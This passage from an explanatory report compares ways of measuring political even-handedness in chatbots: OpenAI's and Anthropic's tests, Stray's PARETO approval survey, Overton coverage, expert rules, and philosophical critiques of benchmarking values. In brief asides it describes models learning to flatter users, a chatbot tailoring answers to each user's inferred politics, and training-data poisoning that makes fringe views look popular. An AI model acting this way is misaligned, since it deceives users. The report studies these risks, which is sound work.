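OpenAI published its test in October 2025, a month before Anthropic's. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. The neutral question about the southern border concerns its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". A model may mirror the user's tone, but its facts, reasoning and coverage should stay neutral.

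The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** echoing the user's political stance and making it stronger.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** leaving out or playing down a legitimate perspective when the user has not asked for one side only.
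- **Political refusal:** declining a political question without a valid reason.

The grader scores each axis and then gives the response an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The Desk's *OpenAI wants to make ChatGPT less woke* (2025) describes an OpenAI example about access to mental health care in the United States. The biased answer called it "unacceptable" that many people wait weeks or months to see a provider. The reference answer listed barriers such as insurance coverage and reported a "severe shortage" of professionals, where "severe" is also a judgment, though a milder one.

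Even the reference answers don't score zero, so a developer has no clear point at which to stop lowering a model's score. Going below the reference answers' score might make the model more balanced, or might only make it better at meeting a strict grader's criteria. The standard, the reference answers and the grader all came from OpenAI, which also used the reference answers to check the grader while refining the grader's instructions.

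The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's worst reported scores for the earlier models are 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% reduction would be three or four hundredths of the scale. Engineers can learn more from where the remaining bias appeared, which was mostly in answers to charged questions. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. The most common problems were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

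OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT responses were political, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about one in 575 of them showed signs of bias, which is still a low rate but less remarkable than the original figure.

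OpenAI's researchers promised more results within months, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterms, still refers readers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

### What outsiders and competitors can do with the tests

Anthropic released all its prompt pairs and grader prompts under a license that lets anyone reuse and adapt them with credit. Outsiders can build a test like OpenAI's but can't rerun the original, because OpenAI published only a table of ten sample questions, definitions of the five axes, some graded examples and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. It left out the detailed criteria for each axis, and The Desk noted that it had not disclosed its full list of prompts.

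Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) soon used Anthropic's release in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They trained a model with their own method and tested it on Anthropic's pairs to see whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar prompts. They also built a test that compares how a model treats parallel subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. One grader checks for 38 manipulative techniques, including selective caveats and uneven skepticism, and another scores how helpful each answer is. The test uses both scores because a model that hedges everything can look balanced on the first alone.

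*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports another experiment with all 1,350 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the training examples, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a closely related model, graded the results. The researchers warned that the grader might simply favor a related model's style, so they treated the scores as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

This work and Amayuelas and colleagues' comparison of graders are the kind of outside scrutiny we would expect if the developers' argument is right. Within a year, independent groups had extended the test to new models and languages and found a serious weakness in it, which they could not have done if the test were private. But their criticism will improve the benchmark only if someone revises it, and in June 2026 Anthropic's public description was still of version 1.

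Publication also encourages competition. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* presented the November scores as a contest, with Claude ahead of ChatGPT and slightly behind Grok and Gemini. A company near the bottom of such a ranking has a commercial reason to improve. This ranking is also harder to dismiss as advertising because Anthropic, which published it, placed two competitors above its own models.

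OpenAI tested only its own models, so its results do not create the same pressure. Customers cannot compare a 30% reduction on OpenAI's scale with a score of 95% on Anthropic's. A shared standard would allow that comparison and give companies evidence to show government buyers who demand political neutrality. Anthropic argues that such a standard would benefit the industry and its customers, and has invited other companies to help create one.

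### How the tests compare with the speech benchmarks

Model graders are fast enough for daily experiments but less repeatable than word error rate. A shared standard for balance would have to specify the grader as well as the prompts, and someone would have to keep that grader available after its developer moved on to newer models.

Anthropic has made its prompts public, which brings it closer than OpenAI to the speech program's use of shared data. But neither company has a strictly held-out test. Anthropic's prompts can end up in the training data of later models. Competitors are less likely to train on OpenAI's unpublished prompts, but OpenAI itself built its test for training as well as evaluation.

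Unlike the National Bureau of Standards, Anthropic competes in the test it runs. It wrote the prompts and instructions, supplied the grader and used it to rank its own models. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), three organizations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, are now helping it review how its models handle free expression. That review covers model behavior more broadly and doesn't put anyone else in charge of the scoring.

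Neither company explains its methods as fully as participants in the speech program had to. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt and examples of the traits it rewards, but not enough for another developer to repeat the training. OpenAI does not explain which changes produced its 30% reduction.

Speech researchers moved to a harder task when systems had mastered the old one, and Anthropic's test may soon need a successor. Later Claude models scored 99% on it, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). Many harder tests are possible, because the original covers mainly US politics and only single replies, not whole conversations. When Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, scores ranged from 69.2% to 99.6%, a range wide enough to separate the models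 again.

Harder test questions would not provide an answer key that both political sides accept. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own definition of a fair answer, and neither has reported whether liberals and conservatives agree with its test's scores.

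## The case for letting opposing sides judge what counts as balanced

Stray and colleagues would have people on opposing sides of an issue judge a model's answers, a task OpenAI and Anthropic leave to a language model. Both sides rate the same answer. They need to agree only on whether it handles the subject acceptably, even if they disagree about the subject itself, such as abortion or gun control.

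### From an essay to a survey

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the idea in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* in February 2025. Stray first rejects two simpler standards. One is that a chatbot should never change anyone's political opinions. A developer could train for this by rewarding answers that leave people's voting intentions unchanged, but the model would then have to hide any good argument that might change a reader's mind. The other is objectivity. A writer can mislead people using only true facts, by leaving some out or choosing unusual examples, so a model also needs a way to decide which facts matter.

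Aiming for the political center doesn't work either. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) points out that moderate opinions are political positions too.

Stray's alternative comes from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree that the text presents their views accurately. He turned this policy into a survey question by asking people whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others. The best answer gets the highest approval rate that every side can reach at once. Stray calls this an "empirical ground truth", because researchers can find it by asking people instead of deciding for themselves what is fair. His moral argument is that people with opposing opinions deserve equal respect, even if their opinions don't have equal merit.

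To illustrate, Stray asked a small Llama model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer leaned towards no, another towards yes, and a third gave arguments for both. He expected the third to do best, but thought even the best possible answer might satisfy only 20% of each side.

A few months later, in *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) planned a year of work in which his team would train a model on survey results, test it with users and then release an automated test that anyone could run. The user tests would also measure whether the model's answers changed people's opinions, and whether better arguments were the reason. The study he published in May 2026 with David Yang, Steven Luo, Miu Nicole Takagi and Serina Chang was narrower. They surveyed people about answers from existing models, did not measure persuasion and left the automated test for later. They also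 dropped the planned factual questions and covered only policy disputes that depend on values.

### Maximum equal approval

Let s1 and s2 be the two sides' approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the answer with maximum equal approval, a researcher first discards every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. The researcher then picks the frontier answer with the smallest gap:

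maximum equal approval = the answer on the Pareto frontier that minimizes |s1 − s2|

Suppose a chatbot could give three answers to a question about raising the minimum wage.

| Answer | Supporters (s1) | Opponents (s2) | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the increase | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Gives the case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Avoids the question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |

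The two sides rate the evasive answer equally, but both prefer the answer that gives both cases, so the researcher discards the evasive one. Of the two that remain, the answer that gives both cases has by far the smaller gap between the sides' ratings, so the researcher chooses it.

With enough answers to choose from, the frontier should include one that both sides approve of equally. Stray and colleagues reason that small changes in wording shift approval slightly, so the frontier should be close to a continuous curve. If it runs from answers that one side prefers to answers that the other prefers, it must cross the line of equal approval. It can cross only once, because one side's approval always falls along the frontier as the other's rises.

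Real studies test only a handful of answers, so how they measure imbalance can matter. Suppose the only candidates score (0.80, 0.60) and (0.55, 0.62). Both are on the frontier. Minimizing the gap selects (0.55, 0.62), which lowers one side's approval by 0.25 to raise the other's by 0.02. Maximizing the approval of the less satisfied side selects (0.80, 0.60), which seems more sensible. Stray and colleagues tried both rules and a third based on ratios, and found that the choice made little difference to their results.

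### How the study worked

The study and its public dataset, called PARETO, cover 20 disputed issues in US politics. For each issue, the researchers searched past opinion surveys for a question that captured the main disagreement, such as whether to tax corporations on their carbon emissions. A participant's answer determined their side on that issue, which avoids treating every dispute as one between liberals and conservatives. Each participant answered questions on four issues, and most gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

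The researchers took 200 prompts from Reddit, ten per issue, and lightly edited them. They ranged from neutral questions to strongly partisan ones. "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" is one of the milder partisan examples.

Each prompt received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. For the balanced answer, it shortened the two one-sided answers to paragraphs of equal length, then added an opening and a closing remark about tradeoffs. The supporters' paragraph came first for half of the prompts.

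The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each read four of the resulting 1,600 answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted "strongly disagree" to 0, "neither agree nor disagree" to 0.5, "agree" to 0.75 and "strongly agree" to 1, then averaged the ratings. A score of 0.70 therefore means that the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 70% of people approved.

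Each answer had only about 19 readers, roughly nine per side. The researchers therefore averaged the results for each type of answer across an issue's ten prompts, giving about 186 readers per type. These averages show that balanced answers about gun control tend to do well, but they are weak evidence about any particular answer.

### What the two sides approved of

The table shows average approval across all 20 issues and the number of issues on which each type of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

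| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

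On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70 with both, while abortion and healthcare were harder. The balanced answers scored nearly the same with both sides, which is informative because equal paragraphs did not guarantee equal approval. One side might have trusted AI less or found its own paragraph weak.

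Balanced answers lost less approval than a developer might fear. On average, people on each side rated the balanced answer about 0.06 lower than one that took their own side, a drop of under 10%. If the drop were large, a company with a balanced chatbot might lose users to one whose chatbot agreed with them. The drop was larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues think these participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One person wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

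The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were more popular with liberals on average, and GPT had the widest gap. The lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers and hate speech most models' default answers were more popular with conservatives. Grok had almost no average lean, partly because it did better with liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and with conservatives on others, such as deportation. Its answers were also less popular overall and reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue. A ranking by lean alone would therefore have put Grok first among the default answers, even though both sides preferred other models.

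Answers to politically charged prompts received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones. OpenAI found the same weakness using a model grader and a different definition of bias, so the weakness is probably not a product of either method.

The result for balanced answers is narrower than the headline claim, because GPT-5.4 wrote all of them using one template. Participants also read replies to a stranger's question, and someone who has just typed their own angry question about immigration may have less patience for a paragraph giving the other side's view.

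Stray and colleagues describe the companies' own tests as proprietary and opaque. That description fits OpenAI's test, but Anthropic has published its prompt pairs and grader instructions. The paper's other criticism, that the tests cover only the liberal-conservative divide, applies to both companies.

### Who counts as a side

Sorting people into two sides requires a question with two answers, and the wording of that question can change which side someone is on. The study's appendix describes the student debt issue in one place as canceling $10,000 per borrower and in another as canceling college debt, with no stated limit. Someone could easily support the smaller measure and oppose the larger one.

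Many disputes also have more than two sides. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people a question about gun control that Stray and colleagues later used, and found six distinct viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, while about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to bear arms.

The definition of maximum equal approval extends to more than two groups, but someone still has to decide which groups to include. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing them from survey data. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population would be entitled to representation, so with four positions a group would need at least a quarter. A view would qualify if enough people held it, regardless of how plausible the researchers found it. Stray warned in his essay that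 this approach could be manipulated, since someone could plant material in a model's training data to make a fringe view look popular.

Equal approval also gives members of a small group more influence. If 90% of people are on one side and 10% on the other, each person in the minority counts nine times as much as each person in the majority. Stray and colleagues see this as a partial reply to critics who say that treating unequal groups identically preserves the imbalance of power. They also point out that the sides often disagree about which is more powerful. The reply is less convincing when the smaller group has more money and influence, as in a dispute over taxing the wealthy.

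### Asking people which way an answer leans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had already used the public as judges in 2025, but they asked whether answers favored Democrats or Republicans. They showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

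This result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint, because even Democratic respondents saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. Republicans saw one in all eight and judged it to be stronger. Overall, respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least.

One answer from an Alibaba model called for abolishing the death penalty because executions allow no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people judged it left-leaning. When the researchers made answers more neutral with a small change to the prompt, respondents also rated them as higher quality.

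A slant rating can show a developer which way to correct a model, but unlike maximum equal approval, it does not penalize refusals or vague answers that people on both sides dislike.

### Counting the viewpoints an answer represents

Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead measure how much of the Overton window a model covers, meaning the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. For each question, their OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints in that range that the model's answer represents. The model's overall score is the average across questions.

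To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own opinion, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. In their gun control example, an answer that covered only two of the six groups, one with 61% of people and one with 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by its popularity, the same answer would score 0.66.

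The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score and 0.48 on the weighted one, after adjustment for differences between questions. Combining the best-covered viewpoints from all eight models' answers raised the unweighted score only to 0.69. These figures suggest that models leave out many people's views, but the evidence for any one small viewpoint is weak, because a group of 5% was only about three of the roughly 60 participants per question.

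A model could also raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing coverage with validity, the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people hold or consider defensible. An answer with all six real views on gun control and six invented ones would have full coverage but 50% validity. Stray and colleagues also object that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval, and that a longer answer is harder to read. Unlike a count of viewpoints, an approval score can reflect both effects.

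Coverage may even conflict with perceived neutrality. Across seven models and 15 questions that appeared in both studies, models with higher OvertonScores tended to be rated as more slanted in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a third of the time.

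### Standards drawn from experts

A developer could instead ask experts to judge balance, on the theory that they notice problems most readers miss. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how Forum AI, the company where they all work, built a neutrality test this way. Hall is the political economist who worked on the slant study.

The company interviewed senior figures from fields such as intelligence, journalism and law, and asked them to explain their verdicts on particular AI answers. Staff experts turned the explanations into a flowchart of rules. The flowchart first sorts prompts by type, because what counts as neutral depends on the request. If a user asks for an argument for one side, providing it is neutral and refusing is a failure. If a question contains a false premise, the answer should correct it without overcorrecting. Questions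 about what a government should do call for a balanced answer.

Maximum equal approval has no rule for one-sided requests. If a student asks for a speech in favor of a higher minimum wage, opponents of the increase may well dislike the speech, but that doesn't make it biased. The Reddit questions in PARETO largely avoid this problem because people were asking for views or explanations. A test of persuasive writing would need something like Anthropic's Paired Prompts, which compares the help each side receives.

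Two experts who had not written the rules applied them to about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. This was above the company's minimum of 0.67, but the margin of error extended down to 0.60. Their agreement on which way the failing answers leaned was 0.65, just below the minimum. An automated judge then reproduced the experts' final neutrality verdicts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

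These figures show that trained people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the public would accept the rules. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set a different standard. They also resolved lasting disagreements by majority vote, so a minority of experts can be outvoted, which can't happen to a side under maximum equal approval. Forum AI doesn't publish its test prompts, to prevent companies from training on them. This protects the test from Goodhart's law, but outsiders must rely on Forum AI's word about what the test contains.

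### Does approval reward flattery?

A model that learns to seek approval may learn to flatter, as OpenAI discovered with its update to GPT-4o. Requiring approval from opposing sides partly protects against this, because an answer that flatters one side tends to annoy the other, as the one-sided answers in PARETO did.

Participants' comments suggest that they rewarded more than agreement. A language model sorted the comments on highly rated answers by the reasons people gave. Agreement with the participant's own view appeared in 36% of comments on one-sided answers but only 10% of those on balanced answers. For balanced answers, 40% praised impartiality even when the answer conflicted with the person's view. However, 88% praised a respectful, neutral tone and only 3% praised the evidence. The short format left little room for evidence, but a developer who optimized for approval might still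 find it easiest to raise approval through a pleasant tone.

The protection also depends on both sides reading the same answer. A chatbot that can infer a user's politics from earlier messages could give liberals and conservatives different answers and please both. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. A survey that shows everyone the same answer would miss this behavior, so researchers would also need to test prompts that reveal the user's politics.

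It may be only a partial safeguard to ask, as Stray originally did, whether an answer fairly included a person's view rather than whether they liked it. When the 2026 study asked about approval, fairness and inclusion separately, the three ratings rose and fell together. Still, average fairness ratings were no more than 2% lower for a balanced answer than for one on the person's own side, so the choice of question affects how much balance appears to lower ratings.

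### Surveys are slow, and simulated respondents are unproven

Surveys are too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a model. Stray and colleagues paid participants $2.25 each, later raised to $3.00 because conservatives took longer to recruit. The total was roughly $17,000 to $22,000, and filling the quotas of liberals and moderates alone took a few days. A large company could afford this before a major release, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model writes during training.

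Stray proposes training a model to predict how each side would rate an answer. Developers already do something similar when they train a reward model on people's choices between answers and use it to guide a chatbot's training. In the 2026 study, he and his colleagues suggest building simulated survey respondents and checking them against the PARETO ratings.

The evidence that this would work is mixed. In May 2025, Hall told Harrison that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and ratings of other answers to the same question, then asked it to predict how well the participant would feel represented by an answer. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the participant's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the language model added very little.

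Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But in each comparison they replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first.

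Simulated respondents would also weaken the main argument for the approach. Conservatives might accept a score because other conservatives supplied half of the ratings. They have less reason to accept a language model's guess about what conservatives think, especially if the company being tested built that model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using automated scores to narrow the candidates and then surveying people about the finalists. A faulty prediction could still eliminate a good model early, but people from the opposing sides would judge the model a company released.

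## The case that contested values have no answer key

Stray and colleagues would let people on opposing sides define a fair answer, but would still give developers a number to maximize. In a position paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lotfi and colleagues doubt that developers should maximize any such number yet. The co-authors include Peter Norvig of Google, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University. They accept that benchmarks drove much of AI's progress on abilities, but question whether the method carries over to values.

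### An argument in four steps

1. Whether a machine can do a task has an answer that does not depend on who evaluates it. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't.
2. Whether a machine does the task in an aligned, interpretable or safe way depends on criteria that people have to work out through deliberation and keep renegotiating.
3. Decades of experience gave researchers confidence that higher scores on tests of ability went with real progress. Nobody has established the same link for alignment or safety.
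4. Researchers therefore need to validate benchmarks separately for these qualities before letting them steer the field.

The argument applies even to values that people can define precisely. Lotfi and colleagues grant that both kinds of success can be defined this way, and they cite Chouldechova's 2017 proof that reasonable definitions of fairness can be incompatible. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will commit another crime. In group A, 50 of 100 people will do so, and in group B, 20 of 100. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the future offenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. But it also wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). Unless the program makes no mistakes or the groups reoffend at the same rate, no adjustment can equalize all three percentages across the groups. Someone therefore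 has to decide which percentage matters most, even though a computer can calculate each one exactly.

The claim about abilities is open to challenge. Dhar (2026) observes that as language models exhausted familiar benchmarks, researchers began to ask what, if anything, the results indicate about capabilities. *Making intelligence* compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests and argues that both set value-laden standards for intelligent performance. If so, testing abilities and testing values differ only in degree. Developers would still need to validate a test of balance, however. Speech researchers could at least ask users whether a high-scoring system typed the right words.

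Lotfi and colleagues support developing metrics for alignment and safety, and object only to using them too early as the main criterion for choosing between ideas. But they do not specify what would count as successful validation, so a developer who agreed with them would still need to know what evidence would be enough.

### Ideas that become useful later

Lotfi and colleagues' other argument is about research that a dominant benchmark discourages. Biologists use the word exaptation for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Some bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, began as parts of the jaw. Lotfi and colleagues think science often advances in the same way, so ideas need to survive long enough for someone to find their later use.

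Developers train neural networks with a method called backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa worked out its mathematical core in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1974 while trying to model political forecasting, and it became popular in machine learning only in 1986. Nobody in AI could have set a benchmark for finding it, because nobody knew the field needed it.

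A benchmark can make new approaches harder to sustain. A researcher with a new approach has to compete against methods that others have tuned for years, and has to do so with software and hardware built around those methods. If reviewers and funders look mainly at scores, the new approach seems like a failure. The LSTM, a type of neural network published in 1997, attracted little attention for about a decade while rival methods did better on the benchmarks of the day, but it later powered voice assistants.

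These examples are better evidence that benchmarks delay ideas than that they destroy them, since neural networks eventually won on benchmarks too. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe innovations that never happened. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but acknowledge that computing costs and the role of industry contribute.

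No single measure dominates research on viewpoint balance yet, so there the argument is a warning about the industry-wide standard that Anthropic wants. Such a standard might crowd out ideas like Stray's definition of neutrality, which has its origins in Wikipedia. If researchers had judged proposals by their scores on Anthropic's test, they might have seen that definition as a distraction.

Lotfi and colleagues propose several remedies:

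- Conferences could rank papers under several systems at once, such as one that rewards novelty and one that rewards benchmark results, and accept the best from each. They could also choose partly by lottery among papers of nearly equal merit.
- Funders could give unconventional work a protected period, followed by a review of what it produced.
- Conferences could treat criticism of benchmarks as research in its own right and give it dedicated tracks.

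They regard these measures as a hedge. If their diagnosis is wrong, the field loses some efficiency, but if it is right, the field is filtering out what it most needs. They also warn that governments are starting to write benchmark practices into regulation, where mistakes would be much harder to correct. A modest version of the hedge for viewpoint balance would be to publish results from several rival tests without combining them into one score.

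### The objection from metaethics

Some philosophers go further and argue that no amount of deliberation would produce a real benchmark for ethics. The best-known statement of this view is *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, by Travis LaCroix, a philosopher, and Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. They released a draft in 2022 and published a revised version in 2025.

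LaCroix and Luccioni begin with moral dilemmas, which some AI researchers have proposed as test items. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would divert the trolley and push the person, while a follower of Kant would refuse to push because that would use a person merely as a means. Philosophers invented such cases to expose conflicts between principles, and LaCroix and Luccioni say the cases have no right answer "by design".

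A researcher could instead take the answers from a survey. The Moral Machine Experiment was an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as its passengers or pedestrians. A car's score could be how often its choices matched the players' choices, but people's opinions don't establish what a car ought to do. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the score would measure agreement with the players, while an advertisement would present the car as more ethical than its competitors.

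LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a true ethics benchmark would need moral facts for its answer key. Moral realists believe that such facts exist independently of anyone's opinion. Emotivists think that moral claims express feelings and so are neither true nor false, while error theorists think that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni do not try to settle this dispute. They argue that AI researchers have assumed, without saying so, that realism is true and that we can know what the moral facts are.

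One reply is that a program can learn to tell unicorns from horses even though unicorns don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that the pictures of unicorns are real and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. Without moral facts, researchers could have accurate data only on things like preferences and social conventions. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that a researcher could perhaps benchmark conventions, which vary between groups, as long as nobody called the result a measure of ethics.

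They also argue that benchmarking ethics would fail even if moral facts existed, because no dataset can include every situation a system might meet. This argument is weaker, because speech recognizers also meet sentences that were in no test, and it was still useful to compare recognizers. Rare situations are a reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee, especially where a mistake could hurt someone.

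### Claims that do not need moral facts

The metaethical objection is strongest against a company that calls its model ethical or fair without qualification. OpenAI and Anthropic can avoid most of it by claiming less. In their 2022 draft, LaCroix and Luccioni recommend statements of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". In that form, Anthropic's November 2025 result would be that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its system prompt, met Anthropic's definition of even-handedness on 94% of paired single requests, mainly about US politics. That statement can be true whether or not there are moral facts. But it can be used to rank the model only against others tested on the same definition, and a rival company could reasonably choose a different one.

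Some recent benchmarks of moral judgment already limit themselves in this way. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, use 1,618 dilemmas to study how closely models agree with human moral judgments. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) instead proposes building shared datasets of what each moral theory requires. Each benchmark currently represents the theories in its own way, so a model can do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another for no clear reason.

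Even a perfect dataset of this kind might reveal little about behavior, since a person can know Kant's views well and still lie. Hancox-Li (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, examines a widely cited benchmark based partly on moral theories and points out that philosophers did not design those theories to measure real-world moral reasoning.

Other researchers score how a model reaches its verdict. *MoReBench* evaluates the reasoning because moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares people's and models' reasons as well as their verdicts, since two judges can agree for different reasons. A *Nature* paper described in UAB Reporter (2026) proposes changing details of a scenario to see whether a model responds to the right ones. For example, a lie to a spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week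 makes no difference. Such a test can detect a model that reacts to irrelevant details, even if researchers haven't settled every moral question.

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test has a similar structure, and the detail it changes is the political side of the request. This works well if the political side should make no difference to the answer, but people dispute whether it should when one side has much stronger evidence. The *Nature* paper accepts that its method does not solve the problem of differing values, and suggests a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

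Developers could also judge an answer by how well it serves a chosen purpose. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) discusses explainable AI, where researchers adopted benchmarks without having correct explanations to compare against. It warns that such benchmarks become "advertisement space", and suggests asking how well an explanation serves its purpose. A developer could likewise decide that a political answer should help readers understand their opponents, then test whether readers can describe the opposing case in terms its supporters recognize. People may agree more easily on that purpose than on a general definition of balance, but they could still disagree about whether it suits an answer about, say, vaccine safety.

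### Translation as a hard case

Translation is a problem for anyone who thinks that a benchmark needs one correct answer, because the field had a successful automatic score for years without one. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002, compares a machine's output with human translations of the same text, called references. It counts how many of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference:

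BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of single words that match, p2 the share of two-word sequences, and so on. A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in a single reference. The brevity penalty lowers the score if the output is shorter than the references, and is otherwise 1.

Suppose the references are "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday" and "On Monday the panel turned down the plan". The table compares two possible outputs.

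| | "The committee approved the proposal on Monday" | "Members voted the plan down on Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Two-word sequences | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Three-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |

The output that reverses the meaning scores far higher. BLEU was still useful because researchers calculated it over a whole test set, where such accidents matter less.

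Church and Hestness find it remarkable that translation researchers agreed on a metric at all. The inventors of that metric, BLEU, had checked that it correlated strongly with human ratings, but only on a small set of translations. In 2003 Franz Och began adjusting translation systems automatically to raise their BLEU scores. This worked very well, although researchers might have expected it to produce bad translations that happened to share many words with the reference translations.

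Better measures eventually displaced BLEU, though such changes tend to be slow. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam explain in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that text generators improved until older metrics, which rely on surface features, often could no longer tell their outputs apart. They add that improved evaluation methods rarely come into wide use.

BLEU therefore disproves the simplest form of the skeptical argument. A crude score can guide years of progress on a task with many right answers, even under heavy optimization. BLEU also meets Lotfi and colleagues' demand for validation, because its inventors first compared it with human judgments.

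### When people disagree with the answer key

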